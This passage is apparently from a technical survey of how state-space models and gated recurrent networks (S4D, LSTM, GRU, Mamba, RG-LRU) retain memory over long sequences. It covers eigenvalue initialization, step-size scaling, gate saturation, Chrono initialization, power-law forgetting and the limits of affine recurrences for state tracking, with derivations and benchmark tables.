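With either S4D-Inv or S4D-Lin, freezing the eigenvalues improved the worst run on five of the six tasks and the best run on four. Freezing removed only about 10% of the trainable parameters, but on several tasks it reduced overfitting and sped up convergence. Random eigenvalues usually did worse when frozen, most clearly on the three image tasks, so gradient descent can partly correct a poor initialization. On Pathfinder, training lengthened the memory of the networks with less suitable eigenvalues, but not beyond the memory that S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin have before training.

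Freezing the eigenvalues helps only slightly except on Retrieval, where the comparison looks unfair to the trained model. A trained S4D-Inv did worse there than a network that started from random eigenvalues, which suggests unstable training or a badly chosen learning rate. Liu and Li's own S4D, with trained eigenvalues, reached 89.5% on Retrieval and 93.1% on Pathfinder, better than any trained S4D-Inv run in the table. The results are therefore better evidence that training good initial eigenvalues adds little on these tasks than that it does harm.

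### Matching the step size to the input

HiPPO assumes a particular weighting of the past and takes no account of how the inputs are correlated. Liu and Li worked out how the correlations should affect Δ. They drew the readout weights at random, as S4D does at the start of training, and asked how large the output can become. For m modes and a sequence of L steps, the mean squared output at the last step is at most

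Δ² · m² · L · μ

where μ is the largest eigenvalue of the input's autocorrelation matrix. This bound holds whenever the real parts are zero or negative.

For inputs normalized to variance 1, μ is 1 if they are independent and L if they are constant. To keep the output from growing with length, Δ should shrink as 1/√L for independent inputs and as 1/L for constant ones. At L = 16,384, these values are 0.0078 and 0.00006. In sequences made from MNIST and CIFAR10 images, μ grew almost in proportion to L, which supports the 1/L rule that earlier work on S4 recommended for other reasons. On a task that required copying independent inputs, a smallest step of 1/√L consistently beat the usual choice of 1/L to 0.1.

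This bound matters mainly for modes that hardly decay. With the usual real part of −1/2, the output stayed stable at every scaling Liu and Li tried. But with this real part, a step size of 1/√L gives a time constant of only 2√L, or 256 steps on Path-X.

They therefore proposed starting some modes with a real part of zero. The discrete eigenvalue exp(iΔω) then has magnitude 1, so the mode oscillates without fading. In a test with 128 steps and 32 modes, the network had to output the sum of the first and last inputs. The network that started with zero real parts learned the distant weight, while the one that started with real parts of −1/2 struggled.

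On the Long Range Arena, Liu and Li set the real parts to zero in a randomly chosen 10% of the state vectors and left them free to move in either direction:

| Initial real parts | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative | 60.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 84.9 |
| 10% at zero | 61.4 | 88.1 | 90.7 | 89.1 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 87.1 |

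Training left an average of 3.1% of the real parts zero or positive, so most of these modes ended up with a finite memory. Modes with positive real parts grow with time, which is tolerable only because the sequences in these tasks have limited length.

Starting at magnitude 1 keeps the signal from distant inputs from vanishing, but the state can still be very sensitive to the parameters. With independent inputs over T steps, a mode's typical sensitivity to its real part is ΔT/√3 times the typical size of its state. At T = 16,384, this factor is 0.6 for Δ = 1/T and 74 for Δ = 1/√T. Changing the real part by 0.001 shifts the state by 0.06% of its typical size with the smaller step and by about 7% with the larger one. The curse of memory is therefore mild with the smaller step but returns with the larger step, which is the one suited to independent inputs.

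### Training something other than eigenvalues

Spectral filtering, a method by Hazan and co-authors for learning linear systems, does without trainable eigenvalues altogether. A mode with a real eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1 gives past inputs the weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. Multiply these by 1 − λ, the input factor that suits a constant input, and average the product of the i-th and j-th weights over all λ from 0 to 1. The result is the matrix

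Z(i,j) = 2 / ((i+j)³ − (i+j))

which contains no parameters. Its leading eigenvectors serve as fixed filters. The layer convolves its input with each filter, and training only has to find how to combine the results.

A few filters are enough because the eigenvalues of Z shrink roughly exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the logarithm of the sequence length. The same small set can reproduce the normalized weights for λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.999, as well as slowly fading memories such as 1/k², which are mixtures of decaying exponentials. For a linear layer with a squared loss, training is a convex problem, and the curse of memory in the sensitivity sense cannot arise because there is no λ to adjust. But the compression relies on λ being real. Complex modes with magnitudes near 1 can oscillate at too many distinguishable angles for a few filters to represent.

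HOPE, by Yu and colleagues, keeps a trainable recurrence but trains its Markov parameters, the weights on past inputs, instead of its eigenvalues. These weights fill a Hankel matrix, the arrangement behind Song's lower bound on the number of states. Song describes HOPE as using Hankel coordinates to obtain a robust parametrization for long memory.

When the trained weights apply directly to past inputs, changing one weight by 0.001 changes the output by 0.001 times a single input, however old that input is. Changing λ by 0.001 from 0.99 changes the weight at lag 100 by about 0.037, and it changes all the other weights too. Free weights also don't have to decay with lag. But each free weight covers only one lag, while a single eigenvalue covers infinitely many, so this approach reduces sensitivity but requires a limited window or more parameters.

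### Learning the memory from the task's own data

Most of the evidence for careful initialization comes from networks that learn a classification task from scratch. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) argued in *Never Train from Scratch* that training this way exaggerates the importance of initialization. They first trained each model to fill in hidden elements of the task's own training sequences, or to predict the next element, and then trained it on the labels. This *self-pretraining* uses no additional data.

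Self-pretraining helped transformers most, since they have no built-in bias toward long memory. At the model sizes of the original benchmark, their average on the Long Range Arena rose from 53.7% to over 81%. A larger transformer improved from 74.3% to 86.2%, about the same as the 86.1% for S4 trained from scratch. S4 itself gained less than a point on average. But on a version of Path-X with 65,536 steps, self-pretraining raised S4 from 67.8% to 87.1%, so even a HiPPO initialization left much to learn on that task.

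Amos and colleagues ran the most direct test of initialization. They compared S4 with a plain diagonal linear recurrence on the ListOps, Text, Image and Path-X tasks. The plain recurrence has neither S4's special parametrization nor the LRU's input factor γ.

| Model | From scratch | After self-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear recurrence | 77 | 83.4 |
| S4 | 82.8 | 84.5 |

Self-pretraining shrank the gap from about 6 points to 1. No model in the study scored much above 60% on ListOps, so the plain recurrence could average 83.4% only if it also did well on Path-X, where the LRU trained from scratch had scored above chance only with γ.

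Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains. Amos and colleagues trained the models that weren't pretrained until their validation performance stopped improving, and they still found significant gains when both approaches used the same amount of computation. When they cut the training data, the relative gain for S4 grew to as much as 30%.

These findings are compatible with the gradient argument of Guan and colleagues. When a label depends on an input the network has forgotten, the readout has no signal to learn from. A hidden pixel, however, can be predicted largely from its neighbours, which even a short memory retains. Self-pretraining therefore provides useful gradients from the start, and the memory can lengthen as the network learns to use more distant elements. Amos and colleagues did not track the eigenvalues during pretraining, so this explanation is a conjecture.

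After pretraining, the weights that S4 gives to past inputs decayed at different rates in different layers and tasks, unlike the uniform decay of the HiPPO initialization. On Text, they were concentrated on more recent inputs than HiPPO's. On Path-X, they peaked at multiples of 128 steps, the width of the image, so the network had learned to use the pixels directly above the current one. A general theory of memory cannot supply such a pattern in advance, and frozen eigenvalues could reproduce it only if their frequencies happened to fit.

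The 65,536-step test did not include the plain recurrence. It is therefore unknown how far self-pretraining can replace a long initial memory on the longest sequences, where forgotten inputs are the greatest obstacle.

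## Input-dependent gates in LSTM-type networks and Mamba

A mode with a fixed eigenvalue has the same time constant for every input. If it can retain a value for 1,000 steps, it also needs about 1,000 steps to clear it. Gated networks avoid this by computing the factor anew at each step:

h(t) = f(t)·h(t−1) + i(t)·x(t).

The *forget gate* f(t) sets how much of the old state to keep, and the *input gate* i(t) sets how much of the new input to write. Despite the forget gate's name, the unit remembers when f is near 1. An input from step s has the weight i(s)·f(s+1)·…·f(t) at step t. If f stays at 0.999 for 1,000 steps, 37% of a stored value remains. A single step with f = 0.01 then leaves only 0.4% of the original value. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) therefore describes the forget gate as an adaptive time constant.

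### Four ways to set the gates

The LSTM computes f and i separately, so a unit can keep its state and add to it at the same time. Each gate is σ(u), where σ is the logistic function and u is a weighted sum of the current input and the network's previous output, plus a bias. The value the LSTM writes is the tanh of another such sum. The original 1997 LSTM had no forget gate, which is equivalent to f = 1.

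The GRU, a simpler design from 2014, has a single update gate z and sets f = 1 − z and i = z, so it keeps less of its old state when it writes more new content.

Mamba arrives at nearly the same rule through its step size. It computes Δ(t) = log(1 + e^u), where u is a weighted sum of the current input plus a bias. For a mode with a = −1, the forget gate is

f = exp(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^u) = 1 − σ(u),

and exact discretization gives the input factor 1 − exp(−Δ) = σ(u). Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, use this form. The time constant is then 1/Δ steps.

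| u | Δ | Kept, f | Written, i | Time constant (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.0009 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 | 1,097 |
| −3 | 0.049 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 21 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.33 |

The same unit can therefore hold its state for about 1,000 steps while ignoring the input (first row) or overwrite 95% of its state in a single step (last row). Mamba's released code uses the simpler input factor Δ, with which the unit would write three times as much in the last row.

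The RG-LRU, which De and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the language models Hawk and Griffin, adds gates to the LRU. Each unit has a trained number a between 0 and 1 and a gate r(t) computed from the input. The unit multiplies its state by f = a^(8r), and its input by √(1−f²) and a second gate. As r approaches 0, the unit again holds its state and ignores the input. But f cannot fall below a⁸, which is initialized between 0.9 and 0.999. At f = 0.9, a unit needs 44 steps to reduce its state to 1%. The RG-LRU can therefore skip irrelevant inputs, but it cannot overwrite a value in one step unless training lowers a.

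*Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) traces the gates of these newer models back to the LSTM and GRU. The main change is that the newer gates depend only on the layer's current input, not its previous state. The update is therefore affine in the state for a given input sequence, so a processor can still merge steps in parallel.

### Where the sensitivity goes

To compare a gate with a fixed eigenvalue, suppose that f = σ(b) is constant, that i = 1 − f, and that the inputs are independent with variance 1. The state is (1−f)·Σ f^k x(t−k), so

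E[h²] = (1−f)²/(1−f²) = (1−f)/(1+f).

In the derivative of the state with respect to f, the input x(t−k) has the coefficient (1−f)·k·f^(k−1) − f^k. The second term appears because raising f also lowers the input factor. Summing the squares over k gives 2/[(1−f)(1+f)³]. The logistic function has slope f(1−f), and multiplying by its square yields the sensitivity to b:

E[(dh/db)²] = 2f²(1−f)/(1+f)³.

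Near f = 1, both the typical state and its typical sensitivity shrink as √(1−f). Their ratio is √2·f/(1+f), which never exceeds 0.71.

| f | Bias b | Typical state | Typical sensitivity to b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.71 |

The same ratio was 71 for a directly trained eigenvalue of 0.99. The logistic function acts as a reparametrization here because b is roughly the logarithm of the time constant.

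This result depends on adding up many small effects. At f = 0.999 the slope f(1−f) is only 0.001, but the bias acts at every step and about 1,000 steps contribute. A gate that has to react to one particular input gets no such sum. If u(s) is the gate's input at step s, its effect on a later state is

dh(t)/du(s) = f^(t−s) · f(1−f) · [h(s−1) − x(s)].

Suppose a unit holds its state with f = 0.999 and should overwrite it when a marker appears, 100 steps before the end of the sequence. The factor in front of the bracket is 0.0009. If the gate were at 0.5 on that step, the factor would be about 0.23, or 250 times as large. To overwrite the state, u has to move from 6.9 to about −4.6, and the slope is smallest at the start of that path, a problem called *saturation*. Adam can take larger steps for a weight whose gradients are consistently small, but that doesn't help much if noise from other inputs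 dominates those gradients.

A gate can also saturate with f near 0. Its slope is then just as small as it is near 1, and at every step the gate erases the state it would need to preserve. Gates therefore largely remove the sensitivity to a long time constant, but the network still has to learn when to write, and a unit that holds its state well gets little signal for learning this.

### Starting with open forget gates

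LSTMs commonly start with a forget bias of 1, which gives f = 0.73 and a time constant of about three steps. A GRU with zero bias starts at f = 0.5. At f = 0.73, about 10⁻¹⁴ of the state remains after 100 steps.

Tallec and Ollivier proposed *Chrono initialization* in 2018 for tasks whose longest delay T is roughly known. For each unit it draws a number u uniformly between 1 and T − 1, then sets the LSTM's forget bias to log u and its input bias to −log u. With no other input to the gates, this gives

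f = u/(1+u) and i = 1/(1+u) = 1 − f,

so the unit starts with a time constant of about u steps. The input bias matters because the LSTM's gates are independent. If i stayed at 1, the typical state would grow in proportion to the square root of the time constant. Chrono initialization couples the gates at the start in the way the GRU always does.

Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, compared Chrono initialization with conventional biases in one-layer LSTMs and GRUs with 64 units. One task was to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 100 to 400 steps, and the other was to output a symbol that had appeared 30 to 250 steps earlier. All 360 networks with Chrono initialization learned their task within 5,000 updates, compared with 120 of the 360 with conventional biases. The experiments also varied the type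 of dropout or similar noise, but no type made as much difference as the biases.

Many of the conventional networks could learn but needed more updates. When Kholodniak and Prokhorov gave 160 runs at the shorter lengths four times as many updates, the number that succeeded rose from 25 to 121. They also chose the longest lengths so that most conventional networks would fail, which enlarges the contrast.

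After 100 updates, the derivative of the adding network's output with respect to the first marked number was 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the conventional GRU and 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the conventional LSTM, compared with about 0.003 and 0.005 with Chrono initialization. The correct value is 1. Early inputs reached the output in the Chrono LSTM, but the network had not yet learned which ones to store, since unmarked numbers had as large an effect as marked ones.

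How fast this sensitivity fades doesn't fully determine what a network can learn. On sequences of 200 and 400 steps, the conventional GRU learned to add, although its sensitivity faded by about 23% per step after 100 updates. The LSTM failed to learn within 5,000 updates, even though its sensitivity faded by only about 12% per step.

Chrono initialization also worked in 119 of 120 runs when the assumed delay was four times too long or too short. Kholodniak and Prokhorov note that in 2020 Gu and co-authors had found it sensitive to the assumed delay in other settings. Gu and co-authors proposed a uniform distribution of initial gates, which needs no estimate of the delay, and an extra gate to counter saturation. In 2019, Chandar and co-authors had proposed recurrent units that don't saturate. The new experiment includes only tasks with one long delay and does not compare chrono initialization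 with a single large bias shared by all units, so it cannot show whether the time constants need to be spread out or only need to be long.

When the two gates are independent, their starting values are chosen separately. *Naju* (2026), a state-space model of this kind, uses a forget bias of 5, which gives a time constant of about 150 steps, and an input bias of −2, which writes 12% of the input to the state. Raising the forget bias to 6 lengthened the time constant to about 400 steps and worsened results. With an input bias of −1, only four of five runs reached the required accuracy at the training length.

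### Signal propagation in untrained networks

The calculation assumes a constant gate, but real gates vary with the input and, in the GRU, with the state. Zucchet and Orvieto checked how much this matters in their test of untrained four-block networks. Each block had a recurrent layer and a gated feedforward layer, and the loss was for next-token prediction on natural text. Gradients grew in the complex diagonal recurrences, but in the LRU they grew only for the angles.

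In a GRU with Chrono initialization, the sizes of the state and of all the gradients stayed roughly constant as the network's memory grew longer. LSTMs showed the same pattern in preliminary runs. Batch normalization limited the total gradient of the complex diagonal network about as well as layer normalization did. Both methods rescale the layer as a whole, whereas a gate scales the input to each unit according to that unit's own time constant.

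For independent inputs, the formula (1−f)/(1+f) predicts a tenfold fall between f = 0.9 and f = 0.99, but the GRU's state was steadier than that. Slow correlations in text probably explain the difference. With the correlations that Zucchet and Orvieto measured in text embeddings, the same calculation gives 0.16 at f = 0.9 and 0.10 at f = 0.99.

In a GRU the state also affects the gates, so the Jacobian is not diagonal. The extra terms are small when the weights from the state to the gates are small, and Zucchet and Orvieto found that this is the case at the start of training. Units with long memories then behave almost like the diagonal linear recurrences in their theory. Training can enlarge those weights, and Zucchet and Orvieto did not analyse GRUs in which it has.

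Their theory does not cover Mamba, because it assumes a constant step size and Mamba's varies. They still expect the same qualitative behaviour, because Mamba's Jacobian stays diagonal. They also expect the theory to be a good guide to Mamba and Hawk at initialization, because both start with gates similar to those set by Chrono initialization, but their test included neither model.

### Initial gates that outlast training

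The choice of initial gates matters partly because training may not readily correct it. In *On the Importance of Gating*, Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) compared models that started with very different gates. Over 200,000 training steps, the models' median time constants went from about 21,000, 297 and 0.2 steps to about 12,000, 315 and 0.2. Their ranking did not change, and they still spanned about five orders of magnitude. These are medians over the heads of separate models, so individual units within a model may have changed more.

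*DAMI* (2026) starts from the same kind of persistence in Gated DeltaNet, a related recurrent layer, and proposes calibrating the time constants of the layer's heads before training.

Tong and colleagues studied how a short initial memory affects learning. In their task, the model receives a series of vectors, each with a label of +1 or −1, then one of the vectors again without its label, and must output the label it was shown. Every vector has a usual label, which the task flips with probability ε. The model can memorize the usual labels and be right with probability 1 − ε, or retrieve the label from the context and always be right.

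Their simplified Mamba layer has a single constant time constant τ. A label shown D steps before the query has faded by the factor α = exp(−D/τ). At the start of training, the contribution of retrieval to the output grows faster than that of memorization by the factor

Pα² / [(1−2ε)(1+α)²]

where P is the number of different vectors. With P = 100 and ε = 0.1, memorization dominates when α is below about 0.09. For a label 100 steps back, that means a time constant of less than about 41 steps.

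A model that memorizes first eventually learns to retrieve, but this takes time of order 1/[α₀·log(1/α₀)], where α₀ is the initial value of α. Doubling the distance squares α₀, so an α₀ of 0.001 falls to 10⁻⁶ and learning takes about 500 times as long. The vanishing gradient therefore returns if the gate starts with a short memory, but it can be hard to notice because the easier solution, memorizing, already gives a fairly low loss.

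In a harder version, the model read up to 512 pairs of keys and values, each eight tokens long, and had to supply the values for the earliest keys. Memorization gives a completely correct answer 43% of the time. Mamba models with weak initial decay reached perfect accuracy, while those with strong initial decay stayed at the memorization level throughout training.

Very slow decay increases error on longer sequences because irrelevant items accumulate in the state. If nothing decays, the error for vectors of dimension d in a context of length ℓ is about Φ(−√(d/(ℓ−1))), where Φ is the normal distribution function. With d = 64, this is 16% at ℓ = 65 and 46% at ℓ = 6,401, which is close to guessing. With decay, retrieval works at any context length if the relevant item is within about τ·log(d/τ) steps. When the relevant items came last, models with stronger initial decay generalized better to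 contexts longer than those in training.

Tong and colleagues also rescaled the decay of a pretrained Mamba model with 1.5 billion parameters before fine-tuning it to call software tools. Making the decay weaker than it was after pretraining moderately improved accuracy and reduced calls to nonexistent tools, but did not affect how well the model handled longer lists of tools.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compared models that have one decay factor for each 128-channel head with models that have one for each channel. After training on a copying task, the shared gates retained nearly everything, while the separate gates split into two groups. About 89 of the 128 channels in each head had long retention in one of the two architectures tested, and about 72 did in the other. The remaining channels kept at most 7 × 10⁻⁶ of their state at each step.

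These models copied less accurately even though their states were nominally the same size. A logistic gate at 10⁻⁵ would have a slope of about 10⁻⁵, so saturation is a plausible reason why these channels never recovered. Another possible reason is that a shared gate receives gradients from all 128 channels, including those that benefit from longer memory. The experiment doesn't test either explanation, but separate parameters led to worse memory here, even though they made fixed eigenvalues easier to train.

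### How training shapes Mamba's gate

In Tong and colleagues' theory, the gate has the same value for every token. Shandirasegaran and colleagues analysed a gate that depends on the token. Their model, a single Mamba layer followed by a small feedforward network, is trained by gradient descent to classify sequences. Some tokens carry a pattern relevant to the class, some carry the pattern of the other class, and the rest are filler. The weights w that compute u(t) = w·x(t) start at zero, so the gate starts at f = 0.5 for every token.

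When the class depends on which pattern occurs more often, w grows in the direction of the relevant patterns. The gate then writes these tokens and hardly responds to the filler. The numbers of training steps and examples needed both grow as 1/(gap)², where the gap is the difference between the fractions of relevant and confusing tokens.

In the second type of data, both patterns occur twice, and the class depends on which pattern's two occurrences are close together. Training lowers w in the directions of the filler tokens. Amplifying one pattern would not help, because both are equally common. The lower w shrinks Δ for the filler tokens, so they leave the state nearly unchanged and the model's memory lasts longer.

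If the members of the confusing pair are far apart, the number of training steps grows roughly as 2^d, where d is the distance between the relevant tokens, and the number of examples grows roughly as the square of that. 2^d is about 1,000 at d = 10 and about a million at d = 20. The base of 2 matches the initial gate value of 0.5, which halves the state at every step. Gates that start closer to 1 would presumably make the growth much slower, as in the Chrono experiments, but the theorem covers only zero initialization.

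Input-dependent steps can also make training less stable on long sequences. To address this, Yu and Erichson (2025) proposed Block-Biased Mamba, which divides the channels into blocks that each compute their own selection. It also adds an input-independent bias to each channel, so some of what the layer writes does not depend on the current token, as in S4. They reported better stability, better results than S4 on the Long Range Arena, and language modelling performance similar to Mamba's.

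### How far back trained Mamba models reach

Because f = exp(Δa), the factors along a sequence multiply to

f(s+1)·…·f(t) = exp(a·[Δ(s+1) + … + Δ(t)]).

The weight an old input retains depends on the sum of Δ over the tokens since then. If a = −1 and Δ averages 0.001, the first token retains 14% of its weight at the end of a 2,000-token text, but only about 10⁻¹⁴ of it at the end of a 32,000-token text. To retain the same fraction at both lengths, the model would have to make its average Δ inversely proportional to the length, but a Δ computed from the current token doesn't depend directly on the length.

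Some channels do hold information for a long time. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba, a language model with 7 billion parameters, lists of up to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it for the object of one statement. The model recalled the first and last statements best and those in the middle worst.

Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels where at least 70% of the state entries kept at least 70% of their value until the end of the list. Keeping 70% over 500 steps requires an average f of about 0.9993. Such channels were rare and concentrated in a few layers. When the researchers set f to zero in these channels at the first statement, the model's recall of that statement dropped sharply. Doing the same in an equal number of random channels had little effect.

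Recall of the last statements was much less durable and fell when random tokens separated the list from the question, which is consistent with short-lived channels holding recent items. Recall of the middle statements was worse when all of them used the same verb. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to a change in Δ that speeds up forgetting.

*Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods that reduce the accumulated decay without retraining the model. DeciMamba drops less important tokens in deeper layers, LongMamba drops tokens in the channels with the longest reach, and MambaExtend rescales the step sizes. Dropping a token has the same effect on the recurrence as setting Δ = 0 at that step.

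Wang and colleagues measured perplexity on PG-19, a dataset of books. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions, so lower is better.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, 780 million parameters | 21 | 2,320 | 7,507 | 7,531 |
| The same with LongMamba | 11.2 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 12.7 |
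| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion parameters | 15 | 129 | 1,142 | 4,642 |
| The same with LongMamba | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 12.8 |

Decay alone cannot explain the collapse of the unmodified models. A model that only forgot distant tokens would still predict about as well as it does on short texts, where it has only recent tokens to use. A perplexity in the thousands suggests that the states have moved outside the range on which the later layers were trained. The most likely cause is the slowest channels, which keep accumulating inputs long past the lengths seen in training. Dropping tokens reduces both decay and accumulation, so we cannot tell from LongMamba's success which reduction helped.

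Wang and colleagues also built a variant that suppresses decay more directly. Its average perplexity was lower than LongMamba's (13.0 against 13.7), but it scored worse on the reasoning tasks of LongBench (9.6 against 13.7). They argue that different long histories must eventually become indistinguishable in a fixed-size state, however little it decays. The LongBench scores are all low, so the comparison is only weak evidence about reasoning, but it shows that a model can have low perplexity on long texts without using distant information well.

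### Exponential and power-law forgetting

A unit with a roughly constant gate forgets exponentially, but a network whose units have many different time constants may not. Suppose the share of units with a time constant near τ falls as τ^(−1−β). At a lag of ℓ steps, mainly the units with time constants above ℓ still contribute, and their share is proportional to ℓ^(−β). The network then forgets as a power law, as do the geometrically spaced modes that approximate 1/k².

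In *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Livi (2026) asks when training produces such a spread. His f(ℓ) (not the forget gate) measures how much gradient survives over a lag of ℓ steps, averaged over the network. The data needed to detect a dependency at that lag grow as f(ℓ)^(−κ), where κ is 2 for ordinary noise and larger for noise with frequent extreme values.

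With κ = 2 and exponential decay f(ℓ) = 0.99^ℓ, f(ℓ)^−κ is about 5 × 10⁸ at a lag of 1,000 steps and 3 × 10¹⁷ at 2,000. With a power law f(ℓ) = 1/ℓ, it is 10⁶ and 4 × 10⁶. The companion paper, *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), derives the longest lag a network can learn from a given amount of data. In this example, 100 times as much data makes that lag ten times longer under the power law, but only about 230 steps longer under the exponential.

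Livi models the logarithm of each unit's decay rate as a random process during training. The average update pulls unusually long time constants back towards the typical value, while occasional very large updates push a few units far beyond it. If these large updates exceed a certain threshold and the pull does not keep growing with distance from the typical value, the two effects balance and the time constants follow a power law. If the pull is stronger, the time constants cluster and forgetting becomes effectively exponential.

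Livi tested this on gated networks of varying complexity. A network with frozen gates kept forgetting exponentially even when he added large random jumps to the updates of its slow units. One with a trainable gate for each unit developed a broad spread of time constants and slow forgetting, along with the large jumps and the pull that the theory predicts. This doesn't show that the jumps caused the spread, and Livi presents them as only one possible route.

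The theory describes late training, when the distribution of time constants has settled. In the models of Tong and colleagues, the time constants had barely changed after 200,000 steps, so a network may keep its initial spread for a long time before the distribution could settle. In any finite network, the power law ends at the time constant of the slowest unit.

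## Holding discrete states without error correction

A memory with many time constants still fades, however slowly. Some tasks need a value that stays exactly the same until an input changes it, such as whether a switch is on or off. Bengio and colleagues argued in 1994 that gradients vanish in a system that stores a bit indefinitely and protects it from noise. State-space models train well on sequences of thousands of steps, so either the argument does not apply to them or they lack one of those two properties. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proved that they lack protection from noise, because a layer whose update is affine in the state cannot hold two states exactly and also correct errors between them.

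### Two stored states and the line between them

For a given sequence of inputs, the successive updates of an SSM layer compose into a single affine map of its state, F(h) = Ah + b. This also holds for Mamba, whose gates depend on the input but not on the state.

Suppose the layer represents a bit by one of two states, c₀ or c₁, and a run of inputs should leave the bit as it is. Then F(c₀) = c₀ and F(c₁) = c₁. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels b and leaves

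A(c₁ − c₀) = c₁ − c₀.

Now let an error push the state part of the way from c₀ towards c₁, to c₀ + s(c₁ − c₀). Applying F gives

F(c₀ + s(c₁ − c₀)) = F(c₀) + sA(c₁ − c₀) = c₀ + s(c₁ − c₀).

If an error moves the state along the line through c₀ and c₁, the state stays where it lands however many times F is applied, because F is the identity on that line. In the one-number recurrence, λh + b can have two resting states only if λ = 1 and b = 0, and then every number is a resting state.

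If the layer stores more than two states, the same proof shows that A is the identity on every linear combination of their differences. The layer can still correct errors in other directions, but those errors don't turn one stored state into another.

The tanh neuron with w = 1.25 corrects errors. Near its resting states, an error of 0.1 shrinks to less than 0.001 in ten steps, and the gradient shrinks with it. Both resting states can attract nearby states because the slope between them rises to 1.25, which pushes states apart. An affine map has the same slope everywhere, and along the line between its stored states that slope is 1, so it preserves both the gradient and the error.

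Real layers rarely preserve anything exactly, and the theorem assumes that they do. But a weaker statement needs no such assumption. For any affine map,

F(c₀ + s(c₁ − c₀)) = F(c₀) + s(F(c₁) − F(c₀)),

so an error that covers 30% of the gap between two states still covers 30% of it afterwards, whether the gap has shrunk or grown. With λ = 0.99, a gap of 1 and an error of 0.3 become 0.37 and 0.11 after 100 steps. Decay makes the error smaller without making the bit any easier to read. It also makes later errors more harmful, because a new error of a given size covers more of a smaller gap.

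Gates make this result less restrictive in two ways. First, the 1994 definition of noise included irrelevant inputs, and a gate that is almost closed for such inputs keeps them out of the state, so there is little to correct. Second, a gate that writes a new value can also erase the old one along with its errors. Sarrof and co-authors proved in 2024 that a Mamba layer can simulate a flip-flop, a memory that each input sets, resets or leaves unchanged. Errors in a flip-flop build up only between writes.

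### Tasks in which no input clears the state

The theorem matters most when each new state depends on the old one, so that the layer can't simply overwrite it. *State tracking* means following a state through a sequence of such updates. Chung and colleagues used three main tasks, which they name after mathematical groups:

- C₂, or parity: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- C₆: a running sum modulo 6.
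- S₃: the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements.

Every input in these tasks is reversible, so no input erases information about the past. By a theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, any finite-state machine can be decomposed into flip-flops and reversible parts of this kind.

Some SSMs can't represent state-tracking tasks such as parity. A single number can track parity if each input of 1 multiplies it by −1 and each 0 leaves it unchanged, but Mamba's factors lie between 0 and 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that, at finite precision, a linear recurrent network can't solve parity for all sequence lengths if its eigenvalues are all real and non-negative. When they extended the eigenvalue range to between −1 and 1, diagonal models trained on sequences of at most 40 steps went from guessing to a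 perfect score on sequences of up to 256 steps.

S₃ is harder to track because the order of its operations matters. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, proved that one diagonal layer cannot track such a group at finite precision, even with complex eigenvalues. They first show that coordinates that shrink, grow or drift contribute nothing, which leaves only rotations, with |λ| = 1. Opposite rotations about two different centres combine into a shift, and repeating that shift moves the state farther and farther from where it started. Two layers are enough for S₃ in principle, but trained multi-layer models often failed to learn it.

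(Merrill and co-authors had found a separate limit in 2024. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) states it as an upper bound on diagonal SSMs of fixed depth. If a standard conjecture about circuits holds, they cannot track the rearrangements of five objects. The three tasks here are easier than that.)

Chung and colleagues trained their models on sequences that started at length 2 and doubled as accuracy improved, up to length 60. They then tested lengths of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest length at which each model reached at least 90% accuracy, first with one layer and then with two. A value of 60 means the model learned the task but passed none of the longer tests.

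| Model | Update | C₂ | C₆ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | failed / 60 | failed / 60 | failed / failed |
| Mamba-3 | Affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | failed / 60 |
| AUSSM | Affine | 1,000 / failed | 200 / 100 | failed / failed |
| Negative Mamba | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated network | Affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
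| State-gated network | Nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| tanh network | Nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Negative Mamba is Mamba with the extended range, and AUSSM uses complex factors of magnitude exactly 1. Gated DeltaProduct has a non-diagonal transition matrix. The token-gated and state-gated networks provide the most informative comparison because both have a dense recurrent matrix and a gate, and they differ only in whether the gate depends on the input alone or also on the state. Chung and colleagues also tested a linear version of the tanh network. It failed in almost every case, but it applies the same matrix to every input and probably cannot represent the tasks.

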